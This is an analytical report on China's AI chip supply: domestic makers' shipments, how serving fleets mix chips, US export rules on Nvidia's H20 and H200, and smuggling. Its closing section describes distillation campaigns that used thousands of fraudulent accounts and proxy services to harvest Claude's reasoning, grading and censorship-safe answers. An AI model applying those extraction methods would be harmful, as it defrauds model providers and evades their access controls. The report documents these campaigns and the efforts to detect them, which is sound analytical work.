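A training cluster like Meituan's needs tens of thousands of matching chips, but a serving fleet can mix chips from different makers. The market research firm IDC counted 1.65 million Chinese AI cards shipped in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*, and slightly more than half came from companies other than Huawei. These non-Huawei cards contribute less to serving than that share suggests, because many seem fairly weak and the stronger ones need the same scarce memory as Huawei's.

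### Shipments

The table gives IDC's figures for 2025 and the first half of 2026. The 2026 figures come from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), which gives only percentages for the smaller makers. Nvidia's 678,000 chips were 34% of the market, so the whole market was about 2 million chips. The table's counts for the smaller makers are their percentages of that total.

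| Maker | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | about 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | about 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | about 80,000 |
| Hygon | about 80,000 | about 60,000 |
| Other Chinese makers | about 260,000 | not given |

Huawei would have to ship more than 900,000 chips in the second half of 2026 to reach the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects.

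Estimates for the smaller makers vary. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham put Cambricon's 2025 shipments at 142,000, about a fifth above IDC's figure. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* counts only high-end cloud accelerators and forecasts 2.123 million from Chinese makers in 2026, an increase of 136%. That implies about 900,000 in 2025, little more than half of IDC's total. Huawei alone shipped around 800,000 that year, so DIGITIMES must either have counted few of the other makers' cards as high-end or have a much lower figure for Huawei. It expects Huawei to account for more than half of the 2026 total, which leaves at most about a million for the other Chinese makers.

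### Alibaba's T-Head

T-Head, Alibaba's chip design company, has the strongest published specifications of the three larger makers. It unveiled its current chip, the Zhenwu M890, in May 2026. *Alibaba’s T-Head builds China’s Nvidia alternative* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the chip has 144 GB of HBM3 and does 0.6 petaflops at 16 bits. That makes it about 0.6 H100-equivalents, compared with 0.79 for Huawei's 910C. *Alibaba's T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 AI Chip for Agentic Workloads* (TMTPost, 2026) reports that the M890 supports number formats from 32 bits down to 4.

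Alibaba claims that its M890 has three times the performance of Nvidia's H20, Wccftech reports. The specifications would support a factor of four in 16-bit arithmetic, but the claim can't hold for memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode. HBM3 delivers at most about 0.8 TB/s per stack, and the M890, with 144 GB, probably has four to six stacks. It should therefore have between 3 and 5 TB/s, compared with 4 TB/s for the H20. The two chips would generate text at similar speeds in small batches, and the M890 would be faster in prefill and large batches.

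Eight M890s have 1,152 GB of memory, enough to hold DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 4-bit form with about 250 GB left for KV caches. For larger models, Alibaba sells the Panjiu AL128, a rack that connects 128 of the chips. Each chip has 800 GB/s of bandwidth to the others, twice the rate in Huawei's CloudMatrix384. Kimi K3's 896 experts would come to seven per chip in such a rack. If the M890 is twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, it can do 1,500 operations in the time it takes to send one byte, or 3,000 if the 800 GB/s counts both directions. DeepSeek's limit for hiding V4-Pro's expert traffic behind computation is 6,144 operations per byte, well above both figures, so the rack's network looks fast enough by these specifications.

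Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s T-Head Launches AI Chip With Triple the Computing Performance* reports that T-Head had shipped 560,000 Zhenwu chips to more than 400 clients by the M890's launch. Peddie attributes all 560,000 to the M890, which can't be right because T-Head only unveiled that chip that day. Most were probably the previous model, the 810E, which has 96 GB of memory, or a similar chip. IDC's counts for 2025 and the first half of 2026 total only about 405,000, so the rest either shipped earlier or weren't counted by IDC, perhaps because Alibaba installed them in its own data centres.

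T-Head says the M890 has three times the 810E's performance. If that refers to arithmetic speed, an 810E is about 0.2 H100-equivalents, and 560,000 of them would have an eighth of the arithmetic speed that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 output. They would have about 30% as much memory as Huawei's output, so they are much more useful for holding and serving models than you would expect from their arithmetic speed.

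Alibaba Cloud runs several clusters of 10,000 Zhenwu chips, according to China Daily's *Chinese AI chips gain huge traction in market*. Alibaba's own Qwen models are the obvious workload for them. TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance* (2026) reports that T-Head plans to release the V900 in the third quarter of 2027, with another threefold gain in performance, and the J900 a year later.

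### Cambricon

Cambricon is an independent company that began as a spin-off of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A single buyer, which Chinese media identify as ByteDance, accounted for about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, according to *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand* (Peddie, 2026). ByteDance reportedly ordered about 200,000 of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 chips in advance. Cambricon and Huawei are the only companies on the Chinese government's approved list for buying AI hardware.

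Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp with support for both Ascend and Cambricon chips, so Cambricon's software could run at least one large model from the day of that model's release. This is evidence that the chips can run a model of R1's size, but it doesn't show how fast they run it or how much of DeepSeek's traffic they carried.

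The company aims to ship 500,000 chips in 2026, but its revenue suggests it will fall far short. It took in 5.99 billion yuan in the first half, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Cabricon sees slowing of growth* (2026). Dividing that by IDC's figure of 100,000 chips gives an average price of about 60,000 yuan ($9,000), less than half of what Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT. At that price, 500,000 chips would bring in 30 billion yuan. Yicai Global's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026) puts revenue for the first nine months at 9.5 billion yuan, so the company would need more than 20 billion in the fourth quarter, nearly six times its third-quarter revenue. If fourth-quarter revenue is similar to the third quarter's, the company will ship around 220,000 chips for the year.

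Supply seems to be a bigger problem than demand. SMIC makes Cambricon's processors on its 7-nanometre-class lines, where Peddie cites reported yields of about 20%. Analysts say the supply and cost of HBM also limit its new chips. At the end of September, Cambricon had 11.7 billion yuan of inventory, more than its revenue for the year so far. Some of that may be wafers and memory stocked for a coming product, in which case shipments could jump in 2027. Cambricon is targeting total revenue of 100 billion yuan over 2026 to 2028, equivalent to about 1.7 million chips at the current average price.

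### Baidu's Kunlunxin

Of the three, Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip unit, has the best public evidence that its chips can be used for training. Hugging Face reports that Baidu used more than 5,000 Kunlun P800 chips to continue pre-training the Qianfan-VL model. Continued pre-training starts from a finished model, so it usually takes much less computation than training from scratch, and the cluster had about a tenth as many chips as Meituan's. But the chips still had to combine their results at every step, and a cluster that can do that should also easily handle the communication needed for serving.

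Kunlunxin filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in January 2026. The Straits Times' *Baidu’s AI chip unit Kunlunxin targets $64.6 billion Hong Kong IPO* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the company wanted a valuation of US$50 billion (S$64.6 billion) and asked investors to buy chips worth three to seven times as much as the shares they planned to buy. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. If it is true, Kunlunxin may be finding it harder to sell its chips than Huawei, whose older 910C has sold out.

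### Smaller makers

Several other companies ship enough chips that they would matter for serving. IDC gives shares of Chinese shipments for three of them, and the table shows how many chips each share represents.

| Maker | Shipments | Business |
|---|---|---|
| Hygon | about 80,000 in 2025 and 60,000 in the first half of 2026 | Revenue and profit growing strongly |
| MetaX | about 66,000 in 2025 | Founded in 2020 by former AMD engineers; revenue up 75% in early 2026, but still losing money |
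| Iluvatar CoreX | about 50,000 in 2025 | Had delivered about 52,000 by the middle of that year |
| Biren | more than 10,000 deployed | Revenue up 2,000% in a year |
| Moore Threads and Enflame | some of the roughly 140,000 cards from all remaining makers in 2025 | Both independent chip specialists |

The entry on Hygon's business comes from Ge (2026), in *Chart of the Day*. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI accelerator supplier Biren posts 2,000% year-over-year revenue growth* is the source for Biren's growth, which is so high mostly because Biren sold little before. Iluvatar's figures are hard to compare because the 52,000 probably includes chips from earlier years. ByteDance is also developing its own chip.

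### Why mixed chips can share serving but not training

Chinese makers now supply more than half of the country's AI chips, but Nvidia still leads in frontier training, according to Li (2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*). One reason is that chips from different makers don't combine into one large cluster. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham point to differences in software, communication systems and number formats.

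Each maker has its own library for combining the chips' results at each training step, and its own fast links, so an Ascend can't simply join a Zhenwu rack. Mixing chips of different speeds can also waste capacity. If a cluster has 10,000 fast chips and 10,000 that are half as fast, and each gets the same share of the text, the fast chips finish early and wait, so the cluster does no more work than the fast chips would alone. Engineers can give the slower chips less text, but they must then tune the division of work for every kind of chip.

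The easiest way to combine two makers' chips would be to give each maker's cluster a complete copy of the model and exchange only gradients between them. For a model with 1.6 trillion weights and two bytes per gradient, each cluster would send about 3.2 TB at every step, which a good data-centre network could carry. The developer would still need two full sets of training kernels, software to pass results between the clusters, and some assurance that differences in rounding wouldn't spoil the training run.

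Hugging Face reports that Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, trained its Ling model on clusters of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips. This could mean that the chips worked on each step together or that Ant moved the model from one maker's chips to another's between stages, which would be much easier. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham say the public evidence for training one model across several makers' chips is limited.

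Serving avoids most of these problems. An operator can run one copy of a model on 32 Ascends, another on eight M890s and a third on a group of Cambricon chips, because the copies never need to communicate with each other. A program in front of them sends each request to a copy with room for it, so a slow copy gets fewer requests. The fleet's total capacity is the sum of its copies' capacities.

Caching makes the routing harder. Another maker's chips might store keys and values in a different format, so if a user's next request went to them, they might have to process the whole conversation again. The operator would therefore want to keep each conversation on one kind of chip.

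Software such as HAMi, from the Chinese company Phancy, can already distribute work among different chips. HAMi works with Kubernetes, the standard open-source program for allocating jobs to servers. An engineer specifies how many accelerators a job needs and how much memory, and HAMi finds cards that have room. It can also divide one card among several small jobs and limit the memory each may use, so that a small model doesn't tie up a whole card. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham list it with SenseTime's SenseCore and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's DeepLink as platforms that can assign separate jobs to different hardware and make it easier to move models between chips. HAMi assigns whole jobs to cards or slices of cards, but it doesn't combine different chips, such as an Ascend and a Zhenwu, into one machine.

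Engineers also have to get the model running on each kind of chip. Yu's team needed twelve patches for Ascend alone, and each additional maker's chips could have faults of their own. Kernels that run on several makers' chips would reduce this work. DeepSeek wrote kernels for V3.2 in TileLang, a language designed for that purpose, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence offers FlagGems, a library of portable operators.

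An operator with stolen weights would probably start with Ascends and add chips from one or two other makers with large fleets, such as T-Head. Porting the large model to a chip with only 10,000 units in the country might not be worth the effort. Those chips could run smaller models, evaluations and experiments instead, which would free Ascends for the large model.

### Competition for memory and wafers

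Chinese HBM can account for only a small part of the other makers' shipments. On Epoch AI's assumptions, the quarter of CXMT's 2026 output that doesn't go to Huawei would be enough for about 70,000 chips with 96 GB each, or 47,000 M890s. T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together shipped about 380,000 chips in the first half of the year alone.

Foreign memory fills some of that gap. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, the other makers got 2.6 million of the 13 million foreign HBM stacks that China obtained before the controls. A chip with 96 GB needs six of the common 16 GB stacks, so 2.6 million stacks could supply about 430,000 such chips, before assembly losses. But these makers shipped nearly 840,000 cards in 2025. Either many of those cards have no HBM or much less than a Zhenwu, or the makers obtained more foreign memory than Epoch AI assumes. The first explanation fits DIGITIMES's low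 count of high-end chips.

As stocks of foreign HBM run out, the makers will depend more on CXMT, and Cambricon and T-Head will compete with Huawei for its HBM. An M890 uses 1.5 times as much memory as the smaller 950DT. Internet companies also compete for CXMT's output. ByteDance has signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, and Tencent has a long-term deal, according to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham. Even if those contracts are for ordinary DRAM, they take up wafers that CXMT could otherwise use for HBM.

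SMIC's capacity is also shared, though it seems less of a constraint. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, a 20% yield implies a die of about 620 mm² and about 17 good dies per wafer. If each Cambricon chip used one such die, making 500,000 chips a year would take about 2,400 wafers a month, or 4% of the advanced capacity that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have. Chips with two dies would take twice as many wafers.

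A new Chinese chip company therefore increases the country's supply of good AI chips if it finds memory or manufacturing capacity that Huawei couldn't have used, or gets more work out of each gigabyte of HBM. Otherwise it may not.

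## The sale of Nvidia's H20 and H200 to China

Chinese developers that can't get enough domestic chips can buy Nvidia's if the US and Chinese governments allow it. The dispute over these sales has centred on the H20 and the H200. The H20 has fast memory but little arithmetic speed, so it runs models well but trains them poorly. The H200 does both well. The US government restricted sales of each chip and later relented, and each time the Chinese government then held back purchases.

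### How the rules measured a chip

Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has required a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. BIS measures chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 does 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its speed doubles at 8 bits, so its TPP stays the same.

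The 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia got around it by slowing the links between chips. Its A800 and H800 kept the full arithmetic speed of the A100 and H100, and Nvidia could sell them freely in China.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed condition and added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Without it, a company could have sold several small chips, each below the TPP limit, that together did the work of a banned one. For data-centre chips, the controls applied in these cases:

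| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 or more |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 or more |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under these limits. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Its die is the same size as the H100's, about 814 mm², so its performance density is 2.9. If its TPP had been 32 points higher, it would have needed a performance density below 1.6 to stay under the limits.

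Neither measure included memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 96 GB of memory and 4 TB/s of bandwidth, more of both than the H100 has.

### What the H20 does well

The table compares four chips, each running a dense model with 70 billion one-byte weights. The task is to summarise 4,000-token contracts, each of which needs about 1.3 GB of KV cache. The figures come from rated speeds and the formulas for prefill and decode, so real systems would be slower.

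| | H20 | H100 | Ascend 910C | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to process one contract (prefill) | 1.9 s | 0.28 s | 0.37 s | 0.28 s |
| Top output speed for one user, tokens per second | 57 | 48 | 46 | 69 |
| Contracts that fit in memory beside the weights | 19 | 7 | 44 | 54 |
| Total output with memory full, tokens per second | 800 | 300 | 1,100 | 1,840 |
| 16-bit arithmetic speed, for training (H100 = 1) | 0.15 | 1 | 0.79 | 1 |

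In this comparison, a single H20 produces more than twice as much text as a single H100, mainly because the H100 has so little memory left for caches after loading the model. Spreading the model over eight chips leaves more memory free on each chip, whether H20 or H100. The H20's arithmetic speed then becomes the limit, and eight H100s produce slightly more text than eight H20s.

The H20 generates text for a single user about a quarter faster than Huawei's 910C, but it has a fifth of the 910C's 8-bit arithmetic speed. It is therefore best used for decode, with other chips handling prefill. For training, a developer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100.

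DeepSeek reportedly used 30,000 H20s, along with other chips, for R1. Those H20s had the combined arithmetic speed of about 4,500 H100s but the combined memory bandwidth of nearly 36,000.

### The H20 in 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. This brought memory bandwidth into the controls on finished chips.

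The Trump administration changed course in July 2025 and told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Beijing warned Chinese companies against buying the chip that same month. Nvidia's H20 sales were $4.6 billion in the quarter when the restriction began. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, put H20 sales for the quarter ending in October 2025 at about $50 million.

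### The January 2026 rule

Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in October 2025 and announced on 8 December that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The US government would receive 25% of the proceeds, which Trump called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the decision into effect in January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously reviewed licence applications with a presumption of refusal. They would now consider each application on its merits for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The table compares several chips with those limits.

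| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 8,000 | No |
| Huawei 910C, for comparison | about 12,500 | 3,200 | |
| Huawei 950DT, for comparison | 8,000 | 4,000 | |

The limits exclude Nvidia's Blackwell generation but allow chips that are better than Huawei's 910C and 950DT in both respects. The new TPP limit is more than four times the 2023 one.

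The rule also limits the total TPP of a product's exports to China and Macau to half the total TPP of that product shipped for use in the United States since it went on sale. Every chip of a given model has the same TPP, so in practice the rule allows one chip for China and Macau for every two shipped for use in the United States. The seller must also certify that the exports won't delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.

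The seller must also confirm that the chips aren't for military or intelligence use, describe the buyer's physical security and list certain foreign customers who would use the chips remotely. Unless BIS agrees, a buyer that rents out computing power must not pass on weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence application. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, but this condition, read literally, would stop a Chinese cloud company from doing so for a model it trained on H200s. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment.

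The testing requirement fits the way the government collects its 25%, which is through a tariff on chips entering the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips enter the United States before going on to China. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the tariff took effect on 15 January, the same day as the rule. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes the chips as imports.

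The rule relaxed the policy only for exports to China and Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still presumed it would deny licences to export the same chips to Chinese companies for data centres in other countries. Guidance dated 31 May confirmed that such exports need a licence (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). On paper, Alibaba could therefore get H200s more easily in Shanghai than in Singapore.

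### Approved chips that Beijing kept out

Chinese companies wanted far more H200s than Nvidia could supply. The Decoder's *China greenlights 400000 Nvidia H200 chip imports for tech giants* reports that they ordered more than 2 million, and that the Chinese government discussed requiring buyers to purchase a quota of domestic chips first. In January the government gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them. But The Standard's *China gives nod to ByteDance Alibaba and Tencent to buy Nvidias H200* cites a source who said the terms were so restrictive that companies weren't placing orders.

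By May the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but no chips had shipped. The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, blamed Beijing, which he said was protecting its own chip industry.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), a press release from 19 November, reports that Nvidia and AMD had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. If all the approved chips were H200s, the volume limit would require at least 1.76 million shipped to American users. The committee objected that the approvals covered Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War lists as Chinese military companies, though that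 listing doesn't by itself bar exports.

Few of the approved chips reached their buyers. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the quantity shipped to mainland China and Hong Kong was "trivial", as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

That month The Information reported that Chinese officials would let Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference where possible. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story from early November, reports that several large internet companies had since obtained about 10,000 H200s each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because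 Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports.

On 17 November Kress, then acting chief executive, announced that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Nvidia had stopped shipping them and left them out of its sales forecast. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Kress didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

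Nvidia didn't publish the number of chips, but Chinese server prices allow a rough estimate. Reuters reported that an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China in late October 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier. The earlier price was about $37,000 per chip, including its share of the rest of the server. At $25,000 to $37,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy roughly 65,000 to 100,000 chips.

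Reuters' figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, which comes from two unnamed people, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At those prices, the chips would be worth at least $15 billion, more than six times what Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may have recorded them as sales to distributors elsewhere or not yet sold them, or the figure may be too high.

The table compares these quantities with Huawei's output, treating every American chip as an H200. AMD's MI325X would count for more.

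| Quantity | Chips | H100-equivalents, arithmetic | H100-equivalents, bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications to BIS | 3.4 million | 3.4 million | 4.9 million |
| Approved by BIS | 879,000 | 879,000 | 1.26 million |
| Reportedly in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 600,000 | 860,000 |
| Upper limit on Beijing's approvals, as reported in July | 200,000 | 200,000 | 290,000 |
| Sold in the quarter to 25 October (estimate) | 65,000 to 100,000 | 65,000 to 100,000 | 90,000 to 140,000 |
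| Huawei's 2026 output, Epoch AI estimate | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 1.15 million |

BIS therefore approved about as much computing power as Huawei was expected to produce all year, but Nvidia's reported sales in the quarter came to about a tenth of that.

### Remote access and smuggling

Nvidia's announcement came a day after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed new limits on remote access to chips. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical exports.

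The rule covers data centres anywhere in the world. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H200s or 220 B300s, far too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. The rule treats data centres as one if they are linked closely enough to work as one. Centres already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

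The rule also requires licences for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Many companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December, ten days after Nvidia reinstated him. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, and said Nvidia had complied with export controls. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he declined to appear on 17 December.

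Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, raised reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, of putting profit ahead of national security (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Their criticism covered licensed sales as well as smuggling.

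### Do sales slow Huawei?

Huang has argued for years that the United States should compete in China rather than abandon the market. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes him calling withdrawal "a disservice to our country". EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports his argument that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, while licensed sales preserve American influence. Lutnick argued similarly in July 2025 that the United States should sell enough to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

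The software part of this argument has some support. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to prefer Nvidia's chips, and therefore its software, for their most important training runs. But DeepSeek has also published good software for serving models on Ascends. Selling more Nvidia chips might therefore keep Chinese labs on CUDA for training but not for serving.

The argument that sales would slow Huawei was weaker in 2026. After the US allowed H200 sales, China limited imports, so Huawei had a protected market anyway. Huawei also didn't have enough memory to meet existing demand, so more H200s might have held down its prices but probably wouldn't have reduced its sales much.

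Huang's supporters could reply that the sales came too late. After Washington restricted the H20 and reversed itself within three months, Chinese officials had good reason to think American supply was unreliable. Beijing might have welcomed imports more readily if the United States had never restricted them. The events of 2026 can't settle whether that is true, but they do show that Washington's permission to sell no longer guarantees Nvidia a market in China.

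### Do sales supply what China lacks?

Opponents of the H20 focused on inference. Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and other former officials and policy experts urged Lutnick in a July 2025 letter to stop the sales. They argued that the chip beats the H100 at inference, which had become central to the progress of reasoning models. The calculations above support their claim about the chip when memory is the limit, but not for prefill or large batches.

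Reinforcement learning strengthens their argument because it consists mostly of inference, so a developer with a modest number of training chips could use H20s to improve its models as well as to serve them. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, more broadly opposes selling China powerful chips or the equipment to make them.

China was short of computing power in 2026. Chinese companies ordered millions of H200s, and the price of an H200 server on the mainland tripled in a year. AsiaOne also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion. These orders are for twice as many chips as Huawei was expected to make that year, although each card is much weaker than an H200.

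It is less clear that the chip shortage was worst for inference. Beijing wanted its limited H200 imports to go to training and Chinese chips to handle inference. Chinese officials apparently thought domestic chips could do more of the inference, even though they were in short supply for inference too. DeepSeek seems to divide its chips the same way.

The chips' specifications support Beijing's choice. The Decoder describes the H200 as about six times as powerful as the H20, which is roughly right for arithmetic speed, but the H200's memory bandwidth is only 1.2 times the H20's. Judging the H200 as an inference chip therefore understates what China would gain from it.

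Even the small deliveries could matter for training. A cluster of 10,000 H200s running at 30% utilization with 16-bit arithmetic would take about 94 days, not counting interruptions, to complete a training run the size of Kimi K3's. A cluster of 50,000 950DTs would take an estimated 49 days, but no Chinese developer is known to have that many. The H200's advantage is smaller for decode, since 10,000 H200s have only as much memory bandwidth as 12,000 950DTs.

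The chips in Hong Kong could make a much bigger difference. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the chips are already in China, and they remain there despite Nvidia's halt. If Beijing let all 600,000 into the mainland, China would gain about two-thirds of the arithmetic speed and three-quarters of the memory bandwidth of Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

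## Distilled models and stolen weights on Chinese hardware

A Chinese operator with enough chips still needs a model to run on them. It could get an American frontier model's abilities by distillation, which means training a new model on the original's answers, or by stealing the original's weights. Distillation requires chips for training as well as serving, but the operator can design the new model to suit Huawei's Ascend chips. If it steals the weights instead, it can skip the training but has to run the model as its American developer built it.

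### The distillation campaigns

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports a total of more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers used proxy services, one of which ran more than 20,000 fake accounts at once.

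DeepSeek collected Claude's step-by-step reasoning and had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which provides scores for reinforcement learning. It also had Claude write censorship-safe replies to politically sensitive questions. Moonshot targeted Claude's abilities in tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision, while MiniMax concentrated on coding agents. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

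Anthropic based its accusations on IP addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It has not published the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the counts. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations.

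OpenAI had made a similar complaint to a House committee on 12 February. It wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed code to collect American models' outputs and had hidden their access behind third-party routers. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The News. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI had been raising the matter privately since shortly after R1's release. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, testified to Congress in April that Google and xAI had made such accusations too.

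The reported numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). The table compares the February figures with those Anthropic published in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

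| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
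| Xiaomi | | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

SenseTime, the seventh company in the September report, bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. The trade in such records is probably harder to stop than fake accounts. Martindale (2026) also makes this point in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

Alibaba had not responded to the June accusation when the *Global Times* published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a Chinese expert formerly of SenseTime, who said that distillation is common across the industry and that the accusations were meant to hold China back. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common but objects to the fake accounts and the lack of permission.

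The US government has largely backed the US companies. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation the core of six Chinese companies' development work. Some of its details look wrong. Its list of models that DeepSeek copied for R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after R1. The agencies also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, whereas Anthropic says Moonshot's campaign targeted its Opus models.

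### How much of the original a copy captures

Nobody has published a good measurement of how much ability a model gains through distillation. The cleanest test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare the two versions. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but gives no figures.

The nearest substitute is a comparison of finished models. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank report from October 2026, cites scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158. The best American score was about 142 in January 2025 and has since risen by roughly 1.2 points a month, so the five-point gap is about four months of progress. But the comparison doesn't show how much Moonshot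 copied and how much its engineers achieved themselves, and SCSP warns against treating the narrowing gap as proof that distillation caused it.

Benchmarks may also overstate a distilled model's ability. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in an April memo that distilled products could appear comparable on select benchmarks, according to ASIS International. A developer copying a model sees only its answers to the prompts they send, so the copy will tend to learn the skills covered by those prompts better than others. Anthropic argues, however, that copied reasoning also helps with other subjects.

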